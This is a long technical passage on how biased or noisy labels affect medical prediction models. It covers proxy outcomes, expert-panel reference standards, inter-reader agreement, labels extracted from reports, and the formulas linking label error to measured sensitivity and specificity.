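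Some researchers want to choose the label without training a full set of models. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes AEquity, a measure based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. With total cost as the label, the measure differed by 0.47 between Black and White high-risk patients. With active chronic conditions as the label, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Differences remained among lower-risk patients, so a good result for high-risk patients does not show that a label is fair for everyone.

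### Extra inputs can make a model worse

Developers usually give a model every feature they have, expecting it to ignore the useless ones. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that this can make predictions worse when the label is biased. Its main example is predicting crime using arrests as the label, but the same reasoning applies to an invented medical case.

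Suppose the target is illness, the label is next year's clinic visits, and two patients each made five visits last year. One lives next door to the clinic and the other 50 miles away. The distant patient is probably sicker, since making five visits took more effort. Next year, though, the neighbour will probably visit more often. Adding distance to the model improves its predictions of visits but pushes its estimates of illness in the wrong direction.

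The general rule is to drop a feature if, among patients who are alike in all the other features, its correlations with the label and the target have opposite signs. Dropping it then lowers the average squared error against the target, provided that the model's prediction is a linear function of that feature. Developers can estimate only the correlation with the label from the training data. To determine the sign of the correlation with the target, they need the target for a sample of patients or an argument based on how the label arises. If the label differs from the target only by random noise unrelated to the features, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that the usual advice holds and more features do no harm.

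They tested the idea on the synthetic data from the 2019 study by training two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, including demographics and past costs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many patients with at least three chronic conditions in the following year each model would enrol. The smaller model enrolled more of these patients at every programme size, and it enrolled more Black patients. Removing past costs made the model rank patients by their health, even though it was still trained to predict cost. This remedy depends on having good health features.

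### What a fairness test on a proxy can establish

The cost algorithm passed a fairness test on its own label but failed the same test on health. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) showed that whether a test on a proxy supports a conclusion about the target depends on whether the proxy is an effect or a cause of the target. They considered a test called sufficiency, which checks whether patients with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group.

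| | Proxy is an effect of the target | Proxy is a cause of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Spending, for illness | High blood pressure, for a later stroke |
| The proxy is unbiased if | Equally ill patients have the same spending in every group | Patients with equal blood pressure have the same stroke risk in every group |
| What follows if it is unbiased | A model that fails the test on the proxy also fails on the target | A model that passes the test on the proxy also passes on the target |

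These results also require that the patient's features affect the second item in the causal chain only through the first. When an unbiased proxy is an effect of the target, passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because noise in the proxy can hide a real gap. Suppose that, at the same score, 30% of one group and 20% of another are ill. By the formula for learned risk, a label with 55% sensitivity and 50% specificity in both groups shrinks that ten-point gap to half a point, which few studies could detect. In a simulation by Mhasawade and colleagues, the gap also looked smaller on the noisier of two unbiased proxies.

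A model that passes the test on a biased proxy usually fails it on the target, unless the proxy's bias happens not to show up among patients with equal scores. Spending is a biased proxy because the health system spends less on Black patients than on other equally ill patients. On the synthetic data, a cost model without race as an input failed the test on both spending and chronic conditions. Adding race made spending about equal across groups at the same score, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions because the model predicted the lower spending on Black patients more accurately.

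These criteria help in reasoning about a proxy, but they cannot be used to detect bias from the proxy alone. The researchers say it is unclear how to identify a biased proxy without at least one unbiased one, and they treated the count of chronic conditions as unbiased. Even that assumption is doubtful, because the count depends on diagnoses. A laboratory value measured in everyone would be a safer choice.

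### Modelling errors that differ between groups

A model can account for the cases a label misses if the developer knows how often this happens in each group. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024) did this for diabetes in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*. An estimated 16% of insured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 29% of those without insurance. A model trained on diagnoses will therefore underestimate the risk for both groups, and by more for the uninsured.

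Their method is Bayesian, which means that it starts from a stated range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and updates these with the data. It is also hierarchical, which means that it has layers, starting with an unobserved severity score that depends on the patient's features. The patient has diabetes if the score is above zero, but a doctor diagnoses it only if the score is above a higher threshold. That threshold is higher still for uninsured people, who must have worse symptoms to get a diagnosis. The model assumes that nobody receives a false diagnosis.

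The diagnoses alone cannot determine the thresholds, because a group with few diagnoses could have little disease or poor access to doctors. Mikhaeil and colleagues set the thresholds from published figures. If 14% of people have diabetes, the average severity score is about −1.8 in log-odds. Raising the threshold by 0.21 leaves about 12% of people with a diagnosis, so doctors miss roughly one case in six, as they do among the insured. Raising it by 0.38 leaves about 10% with a diagnosis, so doctors miss close to 29% of cases, the share missed among the uninsured.

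The researchers tested the model on a national health survey that asks people about diagnoses and also measures their blood sugar, which they used as the true outcome. The model's predicted risks were close to the real rates for both insured and uninsured people, and it performed about as well as a model trained on the blood tests. Ordinary regression on diagnoses underestimated risk, and including insurance as a feature widened the disparity. Overall accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, so the main reason to use the method is its better estimates for each group.

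This was a favourable test, since the published error rates came from the same country and roughly the same years. When the team gave the model wrong values in a separate simulation, accuracy fell, and a wrong value for the link between group and target brought back the systematic errors the method was meant to remove. Loss functions that allow for label errors need the same outside knowledge. A developer who lacks it can still run the model over a range of plausible error rates and see how much the predictions change. Using race this way may also conflict with American law against treating people differently by race, a problem the researchers raise but do not resolve.

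### When a surrogate is good enough

A surrogate label can still be a good choice, because the alternative is often a dataset too small to train on. Suppose a condition affects 5% of patients and a project can afford to scan 2,000 of them, which yields about 100 cases. Codes that capture 80% of cases in a million existing records would supply 40,000 at almost no extra cost. If the codes miss cases evenly across patients, a model trained on the larger dataset will rank patients better. Its scores will be on the wrong scale, but this is easy to correct once the error rates are known.

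Surrogate outcomes are also available sooner. A developer who wants to predict disability ten years after an illness can train a model this year on an outcome measured at three months, as long as the early outcome is related to the later one in the same way in every group. Economists who study long-term effects combine several early outcomes into one index because a single outcome is more likely to miss part of the effect.

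The label that worked better in 2019, a count of chronic conditions, was also a surrogate and came from the same kind of records as the label it replaced. A practical compromise, close to what Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend, is to train on the large surrogate dataset and use the small, directly measured set to choose between labels and decide which features to keep. The 100 scanned cases would be far too few to build a good model, but they could show that one of two candidate labels produces a clearly worse ranking. They would only weakly support comparisons between patient groups, so the project should scan more people from any group whose cases the label is likely to miss.

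## Build an expert reference standard and test its reliability

To check labels on a sample of patients, a developer needs to find out which of them really have the condition. Sometimes one scan or blood test is enough, but many conditions have no such test. Doctors who suspect Crohn's disease in the small bowel, for example, have to weigh several kinds of evidence. In these cases, researchers often ask a panel of experts to review each patient's information and decide whether the patient has the condition.

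Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues (2025), in *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies*, reviewed 318 studies that tested a diagnostic test or model against a panel of experts. Just over half used three or four experts per patient, and 29% used two or fewer. In about a fifth of the studies, the reviewers could not tell how the panel had reached its decisions. This omission is serious because the panel's decisions are also labels, and their quality depends on who reviewed which information and how they settled disagreements.

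### Choose what the readers see

Adding experts helps less than giving them better evidence. *Drivers of bias in diagnostic test accuracy estimates when using expert panels* (2025) simulated panels of 2, 3 and 10 experts who judged patients from the results of four imperfect tests, then scored a fifth test, with a true sensitivity of 80%, against the panels' verdicts. The average error in the fifth test's measured accuracy was the same for all three panel sizes, but it was smaller when the four tests were more accurate. The fifth test's measured sensitivity ranged from 48.5% to 73.4% when the four tests each had 70% sensitivity and specificity, and from 60.1% to 77.4% when they each had 80%.

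Experts who review the same evidence are all limited by what it leaves out. If ten neurologists reviewed the file of the dizzy woman from the first section, most would probably diagnose an inner-ear disorder, because the file contains no scan. Real panels can do better than simulated ones if their members come from different specialties and notice different things, but they still lack the results of tests the patient never had.

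This is a reason to show the panel everything available, except the output of the model under test. Experts who see that output may rely on it, which inflates the model's measured accuracy. This is called incorporation bias. But withholding a test result can also make the panel's diagnosis worse. Kellerhuis and colleagues found that 18% of studies had shown the panel the result under test. They recommend withholding it because it is hard to predict which error will be larger. The protocol for *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a comparison of two kinds of bowel scan, describes a compromise in which the panel gives an opinion without the test result, then sees it and makes a final decision. The protocol rejects this as too laborious for a large study, but it could suit a panel that reviews a few hundred patients.

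Whether the readers should see the model's inputs depends on the target condition. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, five experienced emergency doctors labelled heart tracings without knowing the patients' symptoms, blood tests or outcomes. This design is sound if the target is what the tracing shows, but it would be a poor way to find out who had a heart attack, because some heart attacks leave the tracing normal.

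*Confidence-guided integration of otoscopy videos and tympanometry for middle ear disease diagnosis* tested a model that combines a video of the eardrum with a measurement of how the eardrum responds to air pressure. The clinicians who set the labels saw the video but not the pressure measurement, so the pressure measurement could not influence both the model and its reference standard, but the video did. If the video shows no sign of a disease, the model and the clinicians can both miss it.

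Readers should not see the old label either, because they may let a doubtful label stand if they have to object to change it. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) gave 17 chest radiologists X-rays with a list of findings that language models had extracted from the original reports, and the radiologists marked whether they agreed. Wei and colleagues argue that this is faster than labelling from scratch and helps readers avoid omissions. But they did not have other radiologists label the same X-rays without the list, so they did not measure how often readers let doubtful labels stand.

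### Combine the readings

Kellerhuis and colleagues sort panels into four types. The shares leave out the studies whose method was unclear.

| Panel type | How it reaches a label | Share of studies | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Experts judge alone, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combines their answers | 33% | Others can repeat the procedure exactly | The final label hides close votes |
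| Consensus | Experts discuss every patient | 27% | Experts can point out what others overlooked | A forceful member can sway the rest |
| Staged | Experts judge alone, then discuss the patients on whom they disagree | 11% | The separate readings survive, so researchers can measure agreement | Mistakes that everyone makes never come up for discussion |
| Tiebreaker | Experts judge alone, and another expert decides the disputed cases | 8% | It takes little of the experts' time | One person sets the label for the hardest patients |

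A project should collect separate readings before any discussion, because once the experts have talked, nobody can tell how much they disagreed. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, warns about the influence of "strong personalities" in consensus meetings. In the heart-tracing study, a cardiologist reviewed the tracings without a majority and also a random sample of those that most of the five doctors had called negative, which is a useful check on shared mistakes.

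Specialists sometimes disagree without either of them making a mistake. Gitau's example is the plasma cell, a type of white blood cell that doctors count in bone marrow to diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer. Under the World Health Organization's criteria, the diagnosis requires that at least 10% of the marrow cells be abnormal plasma cells of a single lineage. But plasma cells range continuously from normal to highly abnormal, and no rule states exactly how to classify a borderline cell, so two specialists who classify it differently are applying slightly different standards.

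A model trained on one specialist's labels learns that person's version of the standard. If three specialists vote, a cell that splits them 2–1 gets the same label as one they all agree on. If a project merges data from several hospitals, it mixes their conventions without recording which hospital each label came from. Saving every specialist's answer along with the final label avoids most of this loss of information and lets researchers use statistical models to estimate how reliable each specialist is.

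### Measure agreement with kappa

The share of patients on whom two readers agree can look high even if the readers are unreliable. Suppose that two radiologists each read 100 X-rays and each report a fracture in 10 of them. They both report one in 4 X-rays and both report none in 84, so they agree on 88%. But two people who each picked 10 X-rays at random would agree on 82% on average, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the readers achieved:

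κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. If each radiologist had reported fractures in half of the X-rays, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. Kappas from groups with very different prevalence are therefore hard to compare, so a study should also report the raw counts.

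Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more readers by averaging over all pairs. For graded scales, weighted versions of kappa penalise a disagreement of two grades more than a disagreement of one.

Agreement looks higher when each reader is compared with a majority that includes their own vote. This inflates the kappa of 0.622 that Wei and colleagues report between each radiologist and the majority of the three who read the same X-ray. Comparing readers in pairs avoids the problem. A project can also test whether a different panel would reach the same verdicts. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of a disorder of the passage between the ear and the throat, divided six experts into two panels and gave 20 of the patients to both.

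A high kappa shows that readers agree with each other, but they can still be wrong or be answering a different question from the one intended. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from the images alone and, separately, from the written reports alone. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. The two readers agreed almost perfectly on which reports described consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), with a kappa of 0.94. But the kappa between those report labels and the image labels was only about 0.22.

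The same study shows that the rule for combining readers' labels can matter a lot. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the two image readers had a kappa of only 0.15. Counting the finding only when both had marked it gave labels that agreed poorly with the senior radiologist's (κ = 0.21), while counting it when either had marked it gave close agreement (κ ≈ 0.90). The senior radiologist had apparently treated most disagreements as findings that one reader had overlooked, but another senior radiologist might have treated them as false alarms.

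### Keep a category for indeterminate cases

Panels usually have to answer yes or no, even when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that ten patients each have a 60% chance of having the condition. A panel that must choose will label all ten as cases, although about four do not have it. A model that correctly leaves those four unflagged is then counted as missing four cases. *Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias* (2019) showed in a simulation that this practice distorts the measured accuracy of the test under study.

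It is better to let the experts answer "indeterminate" or give a probability, but only about 5% of the studies in Kellerhuis and colleagues' review recorded how certain the experts were. Some studies dropped the patients on whom the panel disagreed. Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against this, because removing the patients who are hardest to diagnose makes the model look more accurate than it is. Gitau suggests also using the disagreement in training, with "soft" labels that give a borderline cell a probability for each cell type.

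A developer still has to decide how to score indeterminate patients when calculating sensitivity and specificity. The safest approach is to calculate both three times: without these patients, with all of them counted as negative, and with all of them counted as positive. If the three results lead to different conclusions, the data aren't sufficient to choose between them.

### One set of decisions, two standards

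*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, November 2026) shows how much a study's conclusions can depend on the reference standard. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students without medical training judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. They did this twice, at least 28 days apart, once alone and once with predictions from an AI classifier, in random order.

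The X-rays came from a public repository that grades them on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, from 0 (no osteoarthritis) to 4 (severe), with 1 meaning doubtful. Half of the 50 chosen images had grade 0 and half had grade 2 or higher. The classifier was trained on labels from the same repository, and the team chose images so that it would be wrong on 15 of them, which gave the students some wrong predictions to resist.

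Against the repository's labels, AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. The team also had one radiologist and two radiology residents grade the images on the full scale. They worked separately, without knowing the old labels, the classifier's predictions or the students' answers, and then discussed the images whose grades fell on different sides of the yes/no boundary. They gave 23 of the 50 images a final grade of 1, which the team treated as indeterminate. On the remaining 27, AI help raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis.

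The gain shrank mainly because the two analyses scored different images. On the same 27 images, the gain was also not significant when measured against the repository's labels. By those labels, seeing the classifier's prediction raised the students' accuracy by 7.7 points on the 23 indeterminate images and by 2.5 points on the others. In effect, the classifier was steering students towards the repository's answer on images that the panel could not classify. The gain was still not significant when the team put the 23 images back and counted them either all as negative or all as positive.

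The classifier may still have helped, because the 27 images are too few to rule out a benefit as large as the original one. Students' answers on these images also improved by 1.5 points from just before to just after they saw each prediction, a barely significant gain.

The study's counts make it possible to score the classifier itself in four ways.

| Reference standard | Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
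|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 68% (17 of 25) | 72% (18 of 25) | 70% |
| Panel, indeterminate images left out | 27 | 71% (15 of 21) | 100% (6 of 6) | 78% |
| Panel, indeterminate images negative | 50 | 71% (15 of 21) | 69% (20 of 29) | 70% |
| Panel, indeterminate images positive | 50 | 55% (24 of 44) | 100% (6 of 6) | 60% |

The classifier's predictions are the same in every row. Its accuracy is highest when the difficult images are left out, as Kellerhuis and colleagues would expect, but even then it is no better than calling all 27 images positive. How indeterminate images were handled also changed the errors the students seemed to make. When they trusted a mistaken prediction, it was usually a false alarm if indeterminate images counted as negative, and always a missed case if those images counted as positive or were left out.

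The panel was not very reliable. Before the discussion, its Fleiss' kappa was 0.181 on the full five-grade scale and 0.381 on the yes/no call. If half of all the yes/no answers had been yes, a kappa of 0.381 would mean that two readers agreed on 69% of the images, compared with 50% by chance. The kappa for the full scale is low partly because Fleiss' kappa counts a one-grade difference as the same disagreement as a four-grade difference. The readers were within one grade of each other 84% of the time.

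Baltay and colleagues call their panel's labels the "Platinum Standard", but they describe it as a competing standard, not a proven improvement. The panel graded the same sort of X-ray as the repository's readers, so it had no new kind of evidence. Its grades were higher on average (1.43 against 1.22), which could mean that the repository's readers missed mild disease or that the panel overdiagnosed it. The panel's discussions also added variation, because some images with identical sets of individual grades received different final grades.

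The panel moved five images from "no osteoarthritis" to "osteoarthritis" and none in the other direction. The mix of images may partly explain this result, which seems to favour the panel. All the repository's negative images were at grade 0, close to the boundary, while ten of its positive images were at grade 3 or 4 and unlikely to be reclassified. Researchers would need other evidence, such as MRI scans of the same knees, to find out which standard is closer to the truth.

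### Record the conditions under which readers work

The same reader can also give different labels for the same image. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, Olayinka (October 2026) analysed 1,144 spots on microscope images of breast cancer tissue from five patients. Five readers had marked the cell nuclei, first unaided and later with an algorithm's suggestions. Olayinka checked how often their marks matched the output of a separate AI program, which stayed the same throughout.

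Average agreement with the program was 54.7% in both conditions, but in 19.6% of the 5,188 paired readings, a reader agreed with the program in one condition and disagreed in the other. These changes cancelled out in the average because 515 went in one direction and 503 in the other. The program's suggestions may not have caused the changes, since the unaided readings came first and the readers had more practice by the second round.

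The readers marked a nucleus at 83% of the spots and the program at 52%, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 51%. The observed agreement of 54.7% is only slightly higher, which gives a kappa of about 0.07.

Olayinka also estimated how often the program would agree with a future reader similar to these five, which is not a measure of accuracy. The estimate was about 53% under a model that used only the readers' behaviour, with a 95% interval just over one percentage point wide. It rose to about 58% under a model that assumed the same spots are difficult for the program and the readers. Further changes, such as leaving out one patient or allowing other links between the program's errors and the readers', gave estimates from 41% to 65%, so the first model's narrow interval had left out most of the uncertainty.

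A project can guard against some of this by collecting unaided readings first, recording the conditions under which each label was made, and showing each reader some images a second time without telling them.

### Labels that software extracts from reports

Expert panels are too expensive for datasets of hundreds of thousands of images. Most large chest X-ray collections instead use software to turn radiologists' written reports into labels. These labels can be wrong if the software misreads the report or if the report doesn't match the image.

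Some labelling errors are easy to spot. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives the example of an X-ray that software labelled as pneumonia, although the report concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

Language models now make few mistakes of this kind. For *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), a study of a model that writes reports on bone X-rays, two radiologists checked automatically extracted labels against the text of 100 reports and found that 598 of 600 were correct. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 chest CT reports. The new labels matched the existing ones 96.4% of the time (κ = 0.884). Radiologists reviewed 97 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-5.4 in 72. But both studies compared labels with report text, so they did not measure whether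 the reports were right about the images.

Fytas and colleagues measured that second gap. Across 12 types of finding, the image readers marked 794 findings as present, and 59% of these were missing from the reports or recorded there as negative. The reports contained 618 positive findings, and the image readers marked 40% of these as absent. Radiologists had labelled the reports by hand, so better labelling software could not have closed the gap.

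The gap also differed by finding. Three-quarters of the atelectasis cases identified on the images were not positive in the reports, while 63% of the consolidation cases identified in the reports were not positive on the images. One likely reason is that radiologists writing reports can use the patient's history to decide whether a pale patch is consolidation or something else, while the image readers had no history. Neither set of labels is clearly correct. Reports may be a better guide to what is wrong with the patient, while image readings may be a better guide to what a model could find in the image alone.

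The choice of labels can change which model appears best. Fytas and colleagues ranked models against both sets of labels. For pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, the two rankings were nearly identical (correlation 0.96). For atelectasis, the correlation was only about 0.21 among models trained on paired images and reports and then trained further. In a second dataset, labels from the detailed findings agreed poorly with labels from the summary of the same report (κ = 0.31), so a developer should state which section the software used.

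Wei and colleagues compared labels that language models had extracted from reports with radiologists' direct readings of the images. For 619 of the 1,000 X-rays, at least two of the three radiologists did not fully agree with the extracted labels. That figure overstates the number of serious errors because it counts "agree mostly" as disagreement, but the radiologists had also seen the suggested labels, which may have hidden some errors. The team then chose the final 200 X-rays for its benchmark only from the 381 on which at least two radiologists had fully agreed with the labels, favouring those with rare or multiple findings. A model's score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on the other 619.

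A developer who uses extracted labels should check one sample against the source text and another against the images, and report the two error rates separately. The same applies to other facts that software extracts from doctors' notes, such as the time a stroke began, but the second check then needs a source other than the notes.

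## Calculate how label errors change measured sensitivity and specificity

A developer who has checked a label against a better standard knows roughly how often the label is wrong, and can use this to calculate how a model of any given quality will score against the label. The calculation requires the prevalence of the condition and the sensitivity and specificity of both the label and the model.

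A hypothetical hospital tests a model on 10,000 patients, 10% of whom have the target condition. The label has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The model has 90% for both, so it finds more cases than the label but also produces more false positives.

### When the errors are independent

The label alone divides the patients like this:

| | Label says condition | Label says no condition | Total |
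|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Patients without it | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,250 | 8,750 | 10,000 |

The label's own PPV is therefore 800 / 1,250 = 64%, and its NPV is 8,550 / 8,750 = 97.7%.

Suppose the model and the label make their mistakes independently. The model is then equally likely to flag a patient with the condition whether that patient's label is right or wrong. The same is true of false alarms among patients without the condition.

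The study measures sensitivity on the 1,250 patients with a positive label. The model flags 720 (90%) of the 800 who have the condition and 45 (10%) of the 450 who do not, so its measured sensitivity is 765 / 1,250 = 61.2%. Of the 8,750 patients with a negative label, the model leaves unflagged 20 of the 200 who have the condition and 7,695 of the 8,550 who do not, so its measured specificity is 7,715 / 8,750 = 88.2%.

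Label errors reduce the measured sensitivity from 90% to 61.2%. Of the 485 patients counted as misses, 405 do not have the condition, and the model correctly classified them as negative.

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the general formulas. Write p for prevalence, Se and Sp for the model's true rates, and LSe and LSp for the label's:

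apparent sensitivity = [p × Se × LSe + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − LSp)] / [p × LSe + (1 − p)(1 − LSp)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − p) × Sp × LSp + p(1 − Se)(1 − LSe)] / [(1 − p) × LSp + p(1 − LSe)]

Both have a shorter form that makes the loss easier to see:

apparent sensitivity = Se − (1 − label PPV) × (Se + Sp − 1)

apparent specificity = Sp − (1 − label NPV) × (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, measured sensitivity is 0.90 − 0.36 × 0.80 = 0.612 and measured specificity is 0.90 − 0.023 × 0.80 = 0.882. For a useful model, independent label errors can lower these values but not raise them. The label's false positives reduce measured sensitivity, and its missed cases reduce measured specificity. If the label never marks a healthy patient as a case, measured sensitivity is correct however many cases the label misses.

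The last bracket, Se + Sp − 1, is Youden's index. It is 0 for a model whose flags are unrelated to the condition and 1 for a perfect model, so better models lose more points. Label errors also shrink the measured differences between models. A second model with a sensitivity of 80% and the same specificity would have a measured sensitivity of 54.8%, so a real gap of 10 points would be measured as 6.4 points.

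### The ceiling set by the label

A perfect model flags all 1,000 patients with the condition and nobody else. Measured against the label, its sensitivity is 800 / 1,250 = 64%, which is the label's PPV, and its specificity is 8,550 / 8,750 = 97.7%, which is the label's NPV.

Some labels in use would set a lower ceiling on measured sensitivity. The American insurance claims for stroke had a PPV of 54.1% against a registry, so a model that found every registry stroke and nothing else would have a measured sensitivity of 54.1% against the claims. Fytas and colleagues found that 40% of the positive findings in chest X-ray reports were absent from radiologists' readings of the images. A model that reproduced those readings exactly would have a measured sensitivity of 60% against the reports.

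A model can exceed the perfect model's measured sensitivity of 64% by flagging more people. For example, a model with a true sensitivity of 100% and a true specificity of 90% would have a measured sensitivity of 67.6%, because some of its false alarms would be patients wrongly labeled positive. But if the model's errors are independent of the label's, measured sensitivity and specificity cannot add up to more than the label's PPV plus its NPV, which is 161.7% here. If a study reports 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity against this label, the model must share some of the label's errors, unless chance or a wrong estimate of the label's rates explains the excess.

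### The same model at different prevalences

Even sensitivity and specificity change with prevalence when measured against an imperfect reference (Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues, 1981). Here are the example's label and model in populations that differ only in prevalence.

| Prevalence | Measured sensitivity of a perfect model | Measured sensitivity of the example model | Measured specificity of a perfect model | Measured specificity of the example model |
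|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24.6% | 29.7% | 99.6% | 89.7% |
| 10% | 64.0% | 61.2% | 97.7% | 88.2% |
| 30% | 87.3% | 79.8% | 91.7% | 83.4% |
| 50% | 94.1% | 85.3% | 82.6% | 76.1% |
| 80% | 98.5% | 88.8% | 54.3% | 53.4% |

At a prevalence of 2%, the label correctly marks 160 of the 200 real cases and wrongly marks 490 of the 9,800 other patients. The study therefore measures sensitivity on 650 patients, three-quarters of whom do not have the condition. The example model has a higher measured sensitivity than the perfect model because it mistakenly flags some of the patients without the condition whom the label also marks. When the condition is common, label errors mainly distort specificity instead, because the cases that the label misses make up a large share of its negatives.

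Predictive values behave differently. With independent errors, the label changes a flagged group's PPV in the same way that it changes a learned risk:

apparent PPV = PPV × LSe + (1 − PPV) × (1 − LSp).

At 10% prevalence, the example model's true PPV is 50%, but its measured PPV is 42.5%. At 2% prevalence, its true PPV is 15.5% and its measured PPV is 16.6%. With this label, measured PPV is too low when true PPV is above 20% and too high when it is below 20%.

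Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated errors in labels that language models extract from radiology reports. They assigned each of 10,000 synthetic patients a true disease status, then added label errors at rates of up to 10%. At 10% prevalence, a perfect model's measured sensitivity fell to about 53% when label specificity was 90%, even though the labels missed no cases. (The abstract reports that figure for a label specificity of 95%, but the formula gives 69% there.) At 90% prevalence, a label sensitivity of 90% lowered the perfect model's measured specificity to about 53%, even though the labels had no false positives.

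They conclude that a developer who labels a rare finding should worry most about label specificity. This can mean choosing a stricter label that misses more cases. Suppose the example hospital has two labels, each with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and their errors are independent of each other and of the model's. If the hospital counts a patient as a case only when both labels mark that patient, the combined label finds 64% of cases, but its specificity is 99.75%. The model's measured sensitivity rises from 61.2% to 87.3%, close to the true 90%, and its measured specificity falls from 88.2% to 86.9%. Two codes from one hospital stay rarely err independently, so the real gain would be smaller.

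*A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that the reference standard and the prevalence affect accuracy estimates in published test evaluations, and that most sources of bias affect sensitivity more than specificity. Label errors would produce that difference when cases are the minority, but the review also covers causes unrelated to labels, such as how patients were chosen.

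### A laboratory case: tests for campylobacter

Campylobacter is a bacterium that causes diarrhoea. Laboratories diagnose infection by culturing the bacterium from a stool sample, but too much contact with air can stop it from growing. Culture therefore misses some infections, while false positives should be rare because they require contamination.

*Different latent class models were used and evaluated* (Asselineau, Paye and colleagues, 2018) compared culture with four newer tests on samples from 623 patients in Bordeaux and Lyon. It used a latent class model, which treats each patient's true infection status as unobserved and estimates each test's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the tests. The model estimated the prevalence of infection at 10.5% and the sensitivity of culture at 82.1% (plausible range 70% to 90%).

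Using culture as the reference standard made the PPVs of all the newer tests 12 to 18 percentage points too low. The formula gives a loss of the same size. For one test, the latent class model estimated a sensitivity of 98.5% and a specificity of 97.9%, which gives a PPV of about 85% at this prevalence. Measured against a culture that finds 82.1% of infections and has no false positives, its PPV would be 69%.

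The tests' measured sensitivities were also too low, which can happen with independent errors only if culture has some false positives. Culture may have had a few. With a sensitivity of 82.1% and a prevalence of 10.5%, it should have correctly identified 8.6% of the patients as positive, but it was positive in 9.0%. The difference is two or three people, so it could be chance.

Independent errors are plausible here, because a bacterium that dies in air can still leave the proteins and DNA that the newer tests detect. But the study did not fully test that assumption. Its preferred model allowed for correlated errors among the three tests that detect campylobacter proteins and assumed that culture's errors were independent of theirs. If all the tests miss samples with very few bacteria, the newer tests are less sensitive than estimated.

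### When the model and the label err on the same patients

The independence assumption determines how the model's flags are distributed within each group of patients. Without it, the same five numbers are compatible with a wide range of results. In every column of the next table, the model flags 900 of the 1,000 patients with the condition and 900 of the 9,000 without it. The label marks 800 of the patients with the condition and 450 of those without it.

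| | Least possible overlap of errors | Independent errors | Greatest possible overlap of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With the condition** | | | |
| Model and label both positive | 700 | 720 | 800 |
| Only the model positive | 200 | 180 | 100 |
| Only the label positive | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Both negative | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| **Without the condition** | | | |
| Model and label both positive | 0 | 45 | 450 |
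| Only the model positive | 900 | 855 | 450 |
| Only the label positive | 450 | 405 | 0 |
| Both negative | 7,650 | 7,695 | 8,100 |
| **Measured sensitivity** | 56.0% | 61.2% | 100% |
| **Measured specificity** | 87.4% | 88.2% | 93.7% |

In the last column, the model misses 100 patients with the condition, but the label misses them too, so the study records no misses. The model also flags all 450 patients whom the label wrongly marks as having the condition, and the study counts each of these false alarms as a true positive.

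Most of the increase in measured sensitivity comes from shared false positives. If only these rose to their maximum, measured sensitivity would go from 61.2% to 93.6%. If only the shared misses did, it would reach 67.6%. Measured sensitivity would equal the true value of 90% at about three-quarters of the greatest possible overlap in errors, but only because the loss from wrong labels and the gain from shared errors happened to cancel.

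Subtil and colleagues handle dependence by adding one term to each formula. Let a be the share of patients with the condition whom the model and the label both mark, minus the share expected from independent errors, and let b be the same difference among patients without the condition. Measured sensitivity then rises by

[p × a + (1 − p) × b] / share of patients whom the label marks.

With the greatest overlap, a is 0.80 − 0.72 = 0.08 and b is 0.05 − 0.005 = 0.045. The extra term is (0.008 + 0.0405) / 0.125 = 38.8 points, which raises measured sensitivity from 61.2% to 100%. Measured specificity rises by only 0.0485 / 0.875 = 5.5 points, because the same numerator is divided by the much larger share of patients whom the label leaves unmarked.

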